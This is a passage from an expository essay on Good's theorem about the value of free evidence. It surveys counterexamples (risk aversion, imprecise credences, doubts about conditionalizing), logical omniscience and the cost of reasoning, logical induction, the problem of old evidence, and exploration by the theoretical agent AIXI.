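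They also change the example so that she does know what she will prefer. Suppose she gets a slightly longer look when the number is odd, which lets her identify it exactly, but she doesn't notice the extra time. Her credence in odd will be 1 if the number is odd and 2/3 if it is even, so she knows she will buy ODD either way. She has an even chance of winning 40 cents or losing 60, which makes the look worth −10 cents.

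Finally, someone might doubt that she would consider the three positions equally likely. If she gave 80% to the middle one and 10% to each neighbour, she would buy the winning bet, and looking would be worth 40 cents. Ahmed and Salow accept this, but they show that the problem persists, with suitably priced bets, whenever she gives more than 25% to each neighbour. With 40% in the middle and 30% on each side, for example, she would still buy the losing bet at 55 cents. She might even have good reason to consider the three positions equally likely, for example if she had guessed many times and been right a third of the time and never off by more than one position. Human vision may not work like this, but Good's theorem was not supposed to depend on how vision works.

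### Letting a machine place the bet

Suppose she could give the job to a machine that reads the hand exactly and buys ODD if the number is odd and EVEN if it is even. She would win 40 cents every time without learning where the hand was. Ahmed and Salow build on this idea in Conditionality, the principle they propose in place of Good's. They argue that a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to any question whenever she can do so for free.

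If she can program the machine however she likes, she can tell it to do the same thing whatever the answer is. She therefore keeps all her original options and gains some new ones, and the best option on the longer list can't be worse than the best on the original list. The argument requires her to be able to rank her options consistently, but not necessarily by expected utility.

Deriving Good's theorem from Conditionality requires two further premises. The first is that every observation gives the complete answer to some question, which the glance at the clock does not. The second is that once the agent has learned the answer, she will choose as she would have programmed the machine to choose. Ahmed and Salow's second counterexample is an agent who learns the complete answer to a clear question but does not choose that way.

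### Disliking risk

The example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. A fair lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and the agent chooses between A and B on one occasion and between C and D on another. The prizes are in millions of dollars.

| | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B, but D to C, because D makes them certain of a million. No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences. C and D are A and B with an extra million added to each if the number is above 11. Under the Independence axiom, adding the same amount to both options should not change which one is preferred. Good's proof relies on this axiom, which the counterexample drops.

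Suppose that before each choice the agent can find out whether the number is above 11. If it is, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. If it isn't, A is the same gamble as C, and B the same as D, so she can no longer prefer both A to B and D to C. In at least one of the two choices, then, the information could lead her to take the option she now thinks worse, and it could never lead her to a better one.

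Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, use a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows such preferences. In this theory, an agent values a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, but she can give an improvement less weight than its probability. In their main example, the weight is the probability squared. They replace the prizes of 1 and 5 million with $1,000 and $2,000, and treat dollars as utilities. D is then worth 1,000 and C is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990.1, so she prefers D. If she learns that the number is 11 or lower, the value of C rises to (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and she switches to it. If the number is higher, both pay 1,000. Finding out whether the number is 11 or lower therefore amounts to choosing C, which she values at 9.9 less than D.

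A person who gets less utility from each extra dollar doesn't have this problem, since Good's proof allows any utilities. It arises only if she also weighs bad outcomes more heavily than their probabilities warrant. Many decision theorists think this shows that she is irrational. A bookmaker could charge her a dollar to choose D before the news arrived, although D was available for free. Ahmed and Salow describe several replies, including that D was never really free if she was bound to hear the news and change her mind. They also think it would beg the question to defend Independence by appealing to the value of free evidence. Partial information can mislead, and someone who worries about bad outcomes may think the risk too great. They don't say who is right. If it is rational to be this cautious, Good's theorem doesn't hold for every rational agent.

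### Credences without a single number

Some philosophers think a rational agent needn't have a precise credence in everything, and they represent her opinion by a set of probability functions. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, describe two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how the colors are divided between the urns. A fair coin will select an urn, and someone will draw a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1.

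Whatever the division, the overall probability of black is one half, so the bet is worth 1 and she should take it. If she first learns which urn the coin has selected, her credence in black widens from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1, an effect known as dilation. The bet's expected value then ranges from −1 to 3. If she chooses the option with the best minimum expectation, she will decline the bet and get nothing. Under that rule, she should pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning which urn it is. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, under which an agent may pay to avoid free evidence but is never required to.

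Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* mentions another exception, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld described in 1996 and 2008. It concerns credences that are merely finitely additive, meaning that they add up correctly over any finite number of possibilities but not always over infinitely many. Suppose a fair coin decides how to select a whole number. If it lands heads, 1 has probability 1/2, 2 has 1/4, and so on. If it lands tails, every whole number is equally likely, so each must have probability zero, although together they have probability 1. An agent with these credences will become certain of heads when she learns the number, whatever it is, because it had probability zero given tails. She can therefore foresee that she will accept a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 2 on tails, which is now worth −0.5 to her. Good's proof fails here because tails has probability 1/2, but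 the probabilities of tails together with each particular number add up to 0.

Expected utility theory with a single, countably additive probability function was the only theory Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld knew of under which an agent would never pay to avoid free evidence. Neth argues that even this agent might do so.

### Not being sure that one will conditionalize

Neth's agent, Ann, maximises expected utility and has precise credences. A fair coin will be tossed twice, and she can bet on heads or tails for the second toss, or decline. She wins $1 if she bets correctly and loses $2 if she doesn't, so each bet has an expected value of −50 cents and she declines. Watching the first toss can't help her, since she knows the tosses are independent. But she gives a small probability, ε, to committing the gambler's fallacy after watching it. In that case, heads would make her 90% confident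 that the second toss will be tails, and tails would make her 90% confident of heads. She would then make one of the bad bets. Watching the first toss is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars, which is negative however small ε is.

In another example the first toss is useful. The coin has an unknown bias, and if it lands heads Ann should raise her credence in heads next time to 2/3. An even bet for $1 would then be worth 33 cents. But she may also bet on heads at much worse odds, to win $2 or lose $10. This is worth −$2 at a credence of 2/3, but it will tempt her if she overreacts to the first toss and becomes too confident. If she thinks the probability of overreacting is ε, watching is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative when ε is above 1/7. (Neth supposes that she would become 90% confident, but at exactly 90% the two bets are equally good, so she would have to become slightly more confident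 than that.)

In both examples, Neth stipulates that Ann may in fact always conditionalize, and claims only that she shouldn't be certain of it. How she will respond to evidence is a fact about the world like any other. She might have a stroke, or someone might give her a drug that makes people prone to the gambler's fallacy. She can still reasonably plan to conditionalize, just as someone can plan to finish a ten-kilometre race without being certain that she will. Neth uses the same idea to explain why teachers mark essays without looking at the names. A teacher may suspect that he would give too much weight to a student's earlier success if he knew about it.

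Neth proves that if an agent has even a slight doubt that she will conditionalize, free information is harmful in at least one possible decision. The proof assumes that her departures from conditionalization are unrelated to which act is actually best. Neth gives an exception that matters for perfect predictors. If Ann became confident of tails after the first toss because she could foresee the second, she would be departing from conditionalization, but she would bet better.

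*One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) shows what happens when an agent learns a fact but doesn't draw the right conclusions from it. A driver is considering moving into the lane on her left, where there is a truck. A car hidden beyond the truck may also move into that lane. The car does so 15% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when the truck brakes. The truck brakes 10% of the time. The driver's payoff for moving over is 1 if the truck is braking and the hidden car stays where it is, and −1 otherwise. If she can't see the truck, she stays in her lane and gets 0.

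If she sees the truck brake but still thinks the probability of a hidden car moving over is 15%, she changes lanes. The true probability is 60%, so she loses 0.2 on average each time the truck brakes. Averaged over all occasions, seeing the truck is worth −0.02 to her. If she also works out what the braking implies, she stays in her lane, and seeing the truck is worth 0. Xu defines perception without prediction as using what one sees while ignoring what it implies about what one can't see, and finds that its value can be negative. Perception with prediction never has a negative value, which agrees with Good's theorem. The driver who does worse by looking has failed to conditionalize, because she learns that the truck is braking but doesn't update her credence about the car.

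### The same cases with foreknowledge

Looking at the unmarked clock would not harm an agent with foreknowledge. If she already knows that the hand is at 53, she will buy ODD and win 40 cents. A glance that leaves open 52, 53 and 54 is consistent with what she knows, so her credence stays at 1, she buys the same bet, and the glance is worth exactly zero to her.

The same is true of the other cases if she conditionalizes. In Allais's lottery, she knows which number will come up, so she is certain which prize each option would give her, and risk aversion cannot affect her choice. If she had imprecise probabilities, every probability function in her set would give the truth probability 1, so new evidence could not cause dilation. Xu's careless driver would also be safe if she could predict perfectly. She wrongly treated the hidden car as independent of the truck, but if she were already certain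 what the car would do, nothing about the truck should change her mind.

Knowing the chances protects an agent much less. If a random process set the clock, the agent who loses 60 cents already has credences equal to the chances. So does Campbell-Moore and Salow's agent, who avoids learning about her ticket. Logical omniscience wouldn't help either agent, because neither has made an error in deduction. Knowing the chances does help in the urn case. An agent who knew the chance of drawing black from each urn would have precise credences, so learning which urn the coin had selected could not have negative value for her. It would have positive value if one urn held fewer than three black marbles, because she would then decline to bet on a draw from that urn.

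Foreknowledge protects her only if what she learns is true. Das also considers the view that evidence can be false. On this view, if someone looks at a white wall under red light, her evidence includes the false proposition that the wall is red. An agent who already knew the wall was white would have given that proposition a credence of zero, so she couldn't conditionalize on it without dividing by zero.

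She must also respond correctly to what she learns. Unlike Ann, she already knows whether she will, because her foreknowledge covers her own future reasoning. Suppose she knows that both tosses of Ann's fair coin will land heads, and that watching the first will make her lose her certainty and become 90% confident of tails. If she bets now, she will bet on heads and win $1, but if she watches first, she will bet on tails and lose $2. Watching is therefore worth −$3 to her. It would be worth only −50 cents to Ann, even if Ann were certain to commit the fallacy, because Ann has no winning bet to give up.

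A different way of updating could not make the information worth more than zero to her either. Her present choice is already the best available, given what will actually happen, so a later choice from the same options can at most equal it. If she knows she will reason badly, she should bet before the first toss and be willing to pay up to $3 for the chance to do so.

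## A distant digit of pi: what unlimited reasoning removes

A person can work out a distant digit of pi by reasoning alone, but not how a fair coin will land. In his 1967 paper *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability*, Leonard Savage, whose decision theory Good used in his proof, imagined someone who has to bet money on such a digit. To comply fully with Savage's theory, she would have to compute the digit before betting, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved to allow for this cost. He suspected that any such change would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

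No existing computer could reach the digit of pi 10^100 places after the decimal point. A sensible person would give credence 0.5 to its being even, and would pay up to $50 for a ticket worth $100 if it is. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls an agent's credences coherent if no series of bets that fits them would lose in every possible state of the world. Mathematical truths hold in every possible state, so if the digit is in fact odd, the ticket loses in all of them and a credence of 0.5 is incoherent. The only coherent credence that the digit is even is 0 if it is odd and 1 if it is even, although neither the buyer nor the bookmaker selling the ticket can tell which it is.

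The theory therefore treats ignorance of mathematics as irrational, but not ignorance of anything else. Garber finds this absurd. He thinks it is no more irrational not to know the smallest prime above a million than not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

### Knowledge as truth in every remaining world

The same demand appears in the standard logic of knowledge, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). A possible world, in this logic, is a complete way that things could be. If the agent is in world w, some worlds are compatible with everything she knows there, and logicians call these accessible from w. Write R(w) for the set of them, and Kp for "the agent knows that p". Then

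$$Kp \text{ is true at } w \quad \text{if and only if} \quad p \text{ is true at every world in } R(w)$$

A tautology is true at every possible world, so it is true at every accessible one, and she knows it. Suppose she knows p and knows that if p then q. Both claims are true at every accessible world, so q is too, and she knows q. By the same argument, she knows everything that follows from what she knows. The length of the proof makes no difference, because a conclusion that takes a billion steps to reach is still true at every accessible world. Likewise, if she spreads her credence over the accessible worlds, any claim that is true at all of them gets a credence of 1.

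Anyone could find a given digit of pi by a finite calculation from the definition of pi, if she had enough time. The digit is therefore the same in every possible world, and the agent knows it. (By Gödel's theorem, some other mathematical claims do not follow from whatever axioms she accepts, so she might leave those open. A digit of pi is never one of them.)

The coin is different because a world in which it lands either heads or tails contains no contradiction. Unless she has evidence about the toss, she can't eliminate either outcome by deduction, so both worlds are accessible.

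### The coin and the digit

Suppose one bet pays 1 for correctly guessing the toss of a fair coin, and another pays 1 for correctly guessing whether the distant digit is even or odd. A wrong guess costs nothing. An ordinary reasoner expects 0.5 from each bet, but would expect 1 from either if she heard the answer before guessing, so each answer is worth 0.5 to her. A logically omniscient agent already expects 1 from the bet on the digit, so only the answer about the coin is worth anything to her.

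| Agent | Value of the answer about the coin | Value of the answer about the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoner | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Logically omniscient | 0.5 | 0 |
| With foreknowledge | 0 | 0 |

The last value is zero because foreknowledge covers what will happen, including how a bet on the digit will be settled, even though a digit of pi isn't itself an event. If a computer is going to print the digit, an agent with foreknowledge knows what it will print, even if she can't calculate it herself. If nobody ever finds the digit, the bet will never pay out, so knowing the answer is worth nothing to any bettor.

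An agent who knows the objective chances would value the two answers at 0.5 and 0, as the logically omniscient agent does. A mathematical truth has an objective chance of 1, so if her credences match the chances, she is certain of the digit. The two agents differ when they bet on a coin that may be biased, because only the agent who knows the chances knows the bias.

Information can be worth more to a better reasoner. Suppose a card website shuffles its deck with a known program that starts from a seed, a secret number with about 4.3 billion possible values. A bet pays 1 for naming the eighth card. Seeing the first seven cards improves an ordinary player's chance from 1 in 52 to 1 in 45, so it is worth about 0.003 to her. A logically omniscient player knows the order of cards that each seed produces. There are about 674 billion ways to deal seven cards, so if the program scatters its shuffles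 evenly, the seven she sees will almost certainly fit only one seed. She can then name the eighth card, so seeing the first seven is worth about 0.98 to her.

### Perfect play at chess

The result of chess under perfect play is fixed, like a distant digit of pi. The rules limit the length of a game if players must accept a draw whenever the rules allow one, so in principle someone could start from all the final positions and work backwards. A position with White to move is a win for White if at least one move leads to a position that is a win for White. It is a win for Black if every move leads to a win for Black, and otherwise it is a draw. Working back to the opening position gives the result of the game. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced in 2007 that they had done enough of this work on checkers to show that the game is a draw, but the same calculation for chess is far beyond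 any computer.

A logically omniscient agent knows how chess ends under perfect play as soon as she knows the rules. She would pay nothing for an opening manual or for an hour to think. But she doesn't know how tomorrow's game between two grandmasters will end, because the rules don't determine which mistakes they will make.

Even information about her opponent might be worth something to her. Suppose that two of her moves would each lead to a draw against perfect play, but her opponent has prepared a defence to only one of them and will lose if she plays the other. She thinks each move is equally likely to be the one he prepared for. If a win is worth 1 and a draw 0.5, she expects 0.75 without knowing which it is and 1 if she knows, so the information is worth 0.25 to her. It would be worth nothing to an agent that already knew which defence he had prepared.

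### Possible as far as she can tell

Ian Hacking replied to Savage with *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), published in the same journal issue. He proposed that a state should count as possible for a person until she has ruled it out by observation or reasoning. Before she computes the digit, she has ruled out neither "even" nor "odd". Her $50 ticket wins in some of the states that are possible for her, so she isn't incoherent.

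For the two bets, she has four states: heads or tails, combined with even or odd. Two of these are logically impossible, but she doesn't know which two, so she gives each of the four a credence of 0.25. Good's proof applies unchanged, because it sums credence times utility over a set of states and does not require those states to be logically possible. She expects to gain 0.5 from computing whether the digit is even or odd before she guesses. If the computation costs 0.1, she should do it, and if it costs 0.6, she should guess. This accounts for the cost of thinking, as Savage wanted.

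Pettigrew has extended Hacking's proposal to cover how credences should change when someone learns a piece of logic. Suppose a person has credence 0.5 that it will rain on Saturday, 0.4 that it will rain on Sunday, and 0.3 that the weekend won't be dry on both days. Until she notices that the last claim means it will rain on Saturday or on Sunday, Pettigrew's version of coherence allows her any credence in it. Once she notices, her credence must be between 0.5 and 0.9. She has learned something by eliminating some of her possible states, although she may never have had a credence in the sentence "these two claims are equivalent".

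Conditionalization requires a prior credence in what one learns, so Pettigrew uses a looser rule. Some assignment of weights to all the agent's states must reproduce her present credences, and her planned new credences must be the ones she would get by conditionalizing those weights. Many sets of weights may meet these conditions, and he proves a counterpart of Good's theorem that holds for each.

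This also answers the worry that Hacking had made laziness rational. A person deserves criticism for not thinking if the expected gain from thinking outweighs the time and effort it takes, whichever weights one uses. A logic teacher who doubts a simple theorem may therefore be irrational when a first-year student who doubts it isn't, because the teacher could prove it with almost no effort.

Pettigrew also concludes that agents for whom reasoning is free should be logically omniscient, though they may remain ignorant of the world if gathering evidence is not free. Strictly, Good's theorem requires such an agent to work out only what might change her choice, and a digit of pi that nobody will ever bet on wouldn't. In another version of Pettigrew's argument, the agent gains accuracy instead of money, so she should work out every logical fact that would change her credences.

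The drawback is that no logical truth is one that everybody must believe. A person need only be certain of what is true in every state she hasn't ruled out. Critics reply that even this may be too demanding, since she might fail to notice what all those states have in common. Pettigrew answers that she can't have ruled out every state in which a claim is false without realising it. Someone solving a sudoku may cross out eight digits for a square and take a moment to see that the ninth is forced. On Pettigrew's account, she hasn't finished ruling out the alternatives until she sees it. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain how she rules anything out, a question he deliberately leaves to others.

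### Worlds in which logic fails

Hintikka proposed something similar for knowledge in 1975. He allowed the worlds an agent has not ruled out to include impossible ones, whose contradictions she cannot detect. If p and "if p then q" are true in one of these impossible worlds but q is false, she can know both premises without knowing q.

Choosing which impossible worlds to allow is difficult. If any assignment of truth and falsity counts as a world, an agent might know that it is raining and cold without knowing that it is raining, and she need not be able to reason at all. Requiring every world to be closed under even easy, single-step inferences makes her logically omniscient again. A long proof is a series of such steps, so every world would contain the conclusion of every proof.

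Good's theorem applies to these agents under the same conditions as to Hacking's. The agent's weights on her worlds must add up to 1, and exactly one answer must be correct in each world. If she gives weight to a world in which the computer prints only "even" and also prints only "odd", her possible signals overlap, and looking could leave her worse off, as it did the agent with the unmarked clock.

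In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1988), Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern used only logically possible worlds and gave the agent a list of sentences she is aware of. She believes a sentence implicitly if it is true in all her accessible worlds, and explicitly if it is also on her list. The list need not include the logical consequences of its sentences, so she can explicitly believe some sentences without explicitly believing what follows from them.

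If being aware of a sentence only means having it in mind, the logic of awareness doesn't help with Savage's bet. Anyone who offers her the bet will make her aware of the sentence "the digit is even". If that sentence is true, it is true in all her worlds, so she immediately believes it explicitly. Fagin and Halpern also allowed awareness to mean that she can work out whether the sentence is true within some time limit. She then has no explicit belief about the digit, which is the result we want. But she lacks the belief only because the sentence isn't on the list of sentences she is aware of, and the logic doesn't explain why a sentence is on that list. It also has no probabilities or utilities, so no counterpart of Good's theorem can be stated until someone adds them.

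### Changing one's mind without new evidence

Good dealt with logical ignorance by using what he called "evolving", and later "dynamic", probabilities, which change as the agent thinks more, without her observing anything new. For example, a chess program's evaluation of a move changes as it searches, although the position on the board stays the same.

Garber considers a general version of this idea. When an agent learns that a hypothesis h entails a claim e, she must raise her credence in e given h to 1, then adjust her other credences until they are coherent again, or as close to coherent as she can get them. Coherence becomes a goal rather than a condition she must meet at every moment, and the theorems of probability may apply to her only when her inquiries are over.

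Garber could have accepted that, but he also objects that the proposal gives too little guidance. Suppose she gives credence 0.3 to h and e both being true, 0.2 to h being true without e, and 0.5 to h being false. When she learns that h entails e, the 0.2 must go to zero, but several new credences in h would be coherent. She could transfer the 0.2 to the case where both are true, which would leave her credence in h at 0.5, or to the case where h is false, which would reduce it to 0.3. If she renormalised as in conditionalization, it would be 0.375. She could even raise it above 0.5 by also taking some credence from the case where h is false.

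Without a rule for making these changes, thinking can have negative value. Suppose that a chess player values one move at 0.6 and another at 0.5, and knows that she overrates any move she studies. If she studies the second move, she will value it at 0.65, whatever its merits. She will then play it, so by her present estimates the study is worth −0.1. Good's theorem holds again if she trusts her future estimates, the condition Skyrms reported for Jeffrey's rule. This trust requires her to expect that studying a move will, on average, leave her estimate of it unchanged.

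### What a computation is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned these ideas into a way of programming computers in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), which treats each computation as an action. The value of a computation is the expected utility of the move the program will make after the computation, minus the expected utility of the move the program would make now, minus the utility lost to the time spent computing.

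Suppose a program values move A at 0.6 and move B at 0.5, and can search further into the consequences of B. It expects the search to change its estimate of B to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. It would play B if the estimate rose and A if it fell, for an average value of 0.7. The search therefore adds 0.1, and the program should run it if the time it takes is worth less than that. A search that could only change the estimate to 0.55 or 0.45 would be worth nothing, because the program would play A either way. The calculation is the same as for the racing tipster, except that the program already has all the data it needs to make the forecast itself. A logically omniscient agent would gain nothing from any such computation, because it would already know the result.

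Ignoring the time it takes, a computation's value can't be negative if the program's present estimates are the averages of its expected future ones, so Good's theorem has a counterpart here. Russell and Wefald choose computations only approximately, because working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, and a program that tried to do it exactly might never move. For example, they consider computations one at a time, as though each would be the last.

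That approximation can be badly wrong. Suppose the bet is on whether the sum of two distant digits is even. Computing one digit leaves the program's credence at 0.5, because the other digit is equally likely to make the sum even or odd. The two computations are worth 0.5 together, but each is worth nothing alone, so a program that evaluates them one at a time will do neither.

The same regress occurs when an agent buys information about the world. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, point out that deciding whether to buy a piece of information is a new decision that further information might help with, and so on without end. They stop the regress at a fixed depth, and suggest that in practice the cost of inspecting each offer would stop it. Their buyer has a single probability function over every relevant possibility and always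 conditionalizes, so she is logically omniscient in the relevant sense, but she still faces the regress because she lacks facts rather than deductions.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also show that it matters what the buyer remembers. In their example, she can eat raw legumes, rice or boiled legumes. The boiled legumes are best, the rice is unhealthy, and the raw legumes are toxic. She is offered two facts, that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. To help her decide which to buy, she is told that boiling removes the toxins. If she uses this third fact only to choose her purchases and no longer has it when she eats, the best she can do is eat the rice. In their preferred method, she keeps all the information she bought at earlier stages. They prove that a buyer who has not yet seen any of the offers would expect to do at least as well with this method as with any other that uses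 only information she has paid for.

### Prices that nobody can exploit for ever

An agent with incoherent credences will accept bets that are certain to lose. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) weakens the demand for coherence by limiting who can exploit those bets. Its model is a market in mathematical sentences, where a ticket pays 1 if its sentence is true. The prices serve as credences, and they change each day as a slow, reliable process proves more theorems. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. The prices satisfy the paper's criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

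Suppose no fast program can find a pattern in an endless series of distant digits of pi. If the price of "this digit is even" stayed at 0.4, a trader could buy every ticket. About half would pay 1, so the trader would gain 0.1 per ticket on average, and its profits would grow without limit. Prices that meet the criterion must therefore approach 0.5 for digits that the market has not had time to compute. Once the process has proved a particular digit's value, the price of its ticket must eventually move towards 0 or 1. On any given day, many prices are incoherent by Savage's standard, but profiting from them indefinitely would take too much computation.

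Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer could produce such prices, though their method is far too slow to use. Their guarantees also concern the long run. The prices may be unreasonable for any finite period, and no theorem puts a useful limit on its length.

Good's theorem has an approximate counterpart. "Logical Induction" proves that, in the long run, today's prices agree with today's expectations of later prices and defer to those later prices roughly as Skyrms's condition requires. An agent who relied on these prices should therefore come to expect that waiting for better ones would not leave her significantly worse off, if the delay itself had no drawbacks. She would have no such assurance about a single bet on a single day, because the result holds only in the long run.

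### Evidence that is already certain

Unlimited reasoning also affects how evidence can support a theory. On the usual Bayesian account, evidence e confirms a theory h if learning e would raise the agent's credence in h. If she is already certain of e, her credence in h given e is the same as her credence in h, so e can't confirm anything. Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that this conflicts with the history of science. In 1915 Einstein supported his equations for gravity by showing that they explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had established the anomaly more than half a century earlier, and Einstein was certain of it, but it still seems to have been excellent evidence for his theory.

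The Bayesian verdict is right when a scientist builds a theory specifically to account for e and knows from the start that it does. In that case, e should not raise her confidence in the theory any further. Eells agrees with Garber about this in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, but adds that the theory may have other virtues, such as simplicity.

In other cases the evidence has already raised a person's confidence in the theory. Someone who learned about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit after learning Einstein's theory, for example, can't become more confident for the same reason again. Garber suggests that we can still call the anomaly evidence, because it would have raised her confidence if she hadn't known about it. But it may be impossible to say what she would have believed in that case. Eells gives the example of someone whose life was once saved by knowing the evidence. Without that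 knowledge he would be dead and have no credences at all. Eells prefers to say that something is part of a person's evidence for a theory if learning it once raised her credence in that theory.

On this view, what counts as evidence can depend on the order in which she learned things. In Eells's example, her credence in a theory starts at 0.5. It would be 0.7 given e, 0.9 given another fact f, and 0.8 given both. If she learns e first, it raises her credence from 0.5 to 0.7 and is evidence for the theory. If she learns f first, e lowers her credence from 0.9 to 0.8 and is evidence against it. Eells also describes a test, suggested by Skyrms, that ignores the order and compares her credence given all her evidence with what it would be given everything except e. By that test, e doesn't support the theory in either order, because 0.8 is less than 0.9.

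None of this helps with Einstein himself, who knew about Mercury before he had the theory and became more confident in it when he saw the connection. Garber proposes that Einstein learned the logical fact that his theory entailed e. An agent with standard, coherent credences can't make this discovery, because it already gives every entailment a credence of 1. Einstein also couldn't have learned it by ruling out the possibility that his theory was true and the anomaly didn't exist, because he was certain of the anomaly and so already gave that possibility a credence of zero.

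Garber's solution, as Eells describes it, is to add sentences of the form "h entails e" to the agent's language and treat them as if they had no internal structure. She can then have any credence in them, apart from some constraints that Garber adds to give the word "entails" its meaning. Suppose that she is certain of e and divides her credence like this:

| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
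|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Her credence in h is 0.3. If she then proves that h entails e, only the first column remains, and her credence in h rises to 0.5. With different numbers her credence could have fallen, so the proposal allows old evidence to support a theory without explaining why it should. Eells notes that Garber offers little argument for why it should, and that Richard Jeffrey concentrated on supplying that argument.

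A logically omniscient agent can't make Einstein's discovery. Whenever she considers a new theory, she sees at once which of her past observations it entails, and her initial credence in the theory already takes them into account. Garber therefore thinks the Bayesian conclusion is exactly right for her, and that old evidence is a problem only for agents who can be slow to see what follows from what. She can still become more confident in the theory by observing something new.

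For an agent with foreknowledge, everything she will ever observe is old evidence. Even if her reasoning were limited, a proof could not change her mind about a theory the way Einstein's calculation changed his, because writing a proof down or thinking it through is an event, and she foresees every event. She already knows every proof that anyone will find, including her own, just as she knows which digit the computer will print.

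## AIXI and its variants: unlimited computation in an unknown world

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, a theoretical agent that has unlimited computing power but doesn't know what kind of world it is in. AIXI gains nothing from being told a digit of pi, because it can compute any digit itself. But it has to learn how its world behaves by acting, and much of what it learns requires actions that may turn out badly.

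### A weighted list of every computable world

In each round, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to collect as much reward as it can. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept after any history of actions and percepts, and AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could compute (in a slightly extended sense of "compute"). *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the formal definition. One standard choice of initial weights gives environment ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program for it.

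An environment with a 10-bit program therefore starts with eight times the weight of one with a 13-bit program. If AIXI then receives a percept that was twice as probable in the second environment, the ratio falls to four, as conditionalization requires. The weighted sum of all the environments' predictions is the mixture ξ:

$$\xi(e \mid a) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e \mid a)$$

Here ν(e | a) is the probability that environment ν produces the percepts e if the agent takes the actions a. Ray Solomonoff had proposed this way of predicting in 1964, for an observer who only watches. Hutter added the choice of actions. After a history h, the value of an action a is

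$$V(h,a) = \sum_{e} \xi(e \mid h,a)\,\Bigl[\,r(e) + \max_{a'} V(hae,\,a')\Bigr]$$

where r(e) is the reward in percept e. In the last round nothing follows, so the value is just the expected reward. AIXI can start there and work backwards, as one could with the final positions in chess, and it takes the action with the highest value. If there is no last round, it gives later rewards less weight so that the total stays finite.

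The maximum is inside the sum because AIXI chooses its next action after seeing the percept. Good's theorem compares a sum of maxima with a maximum of sums, and this formula has a sum of maxima in every round. AIXI therefore values the information an action might provide exactly to the extent that it could raise later rewards, and needs no separate reward for curiosity.

No real machine could run AIXI. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no program can even approximate it with a series of guesses that eventually settle on its choices, although such a program does exist for an agent that accepts slightly less reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents AIQI, a similar agent that doesn't need a list of possible worlds. AIQI applies Bayesian inference to rules for predicting its own future total reward, so it doesn't have to predict what it will see.

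### Knowing which world it is

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau define an informed counterpart to each of their learning agents. It has the same aim and computing power, but knows the true environment from the start and plans with it instead of the mixture. Leike and Hutter list the informed agent's behaviour among proposed standards of optimality, but note that no agent can meet this standard without knowing the environment in advance.

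AIXI's list includes both deterministic and random environments. (*Quantum AIXI* (2025) replaces this classical assumption, among others, in a version of the agent for quantum information.) The informed agent can work out exactly what would follow from any action if the true environment is deterministic, but only the probability of each outcome if it is random.

The gambler at the racetrack only needed to know which horse would win, because the bet didn't affect the race. AIXI's observations depend on its actions, so it could in principle know everything it will ever see without knowing what it would have seen if it had acted differently. In the rest of this discussion of AIXI, foreknowledge includes knowing what would follow from the actions the agent doesn't take.

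When Solomonoff's method predicts a deterministic binary sequence, its total number of mistakes is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity. AIXI likewise learns from experience to predict accurately how much reward its own course of action will bring. But Leike and Hutter point out that it generally doesn't learn how much reward other courses of action would have brought.

### Is an untried option worth one trial?

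Suppose that a known option gives a reward of 0.6 in every round. An untried option always gives 0.9, with probability 0.3, or always gives 0.3, with probability 0.7. Its expected reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, so trying it once lowers the expected reward for that round by 0.12. But one trial shows which reward the option gives, so the agent can take the better option in every later round, for an expected reward of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69 per round.

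| Rounds left | Never try it | Try it once, then choose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.17 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.86 | +0.06 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.69 | +0.69 |

The information is worth 0.09 for each round after the trial, and the trial lowers the expected reward in its own round by 0.12, so it is worth making if at least three rounds are left, counting the trial itself. If the game has no last round and each round counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the trial is worth making when that fraction is above 4/7. An agent that cares less about the future should stay with the 0.6. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which uses AIXI as a model of the most intelligent agent possible, points out that exploring too much or too little can reduce AIXI's reward.

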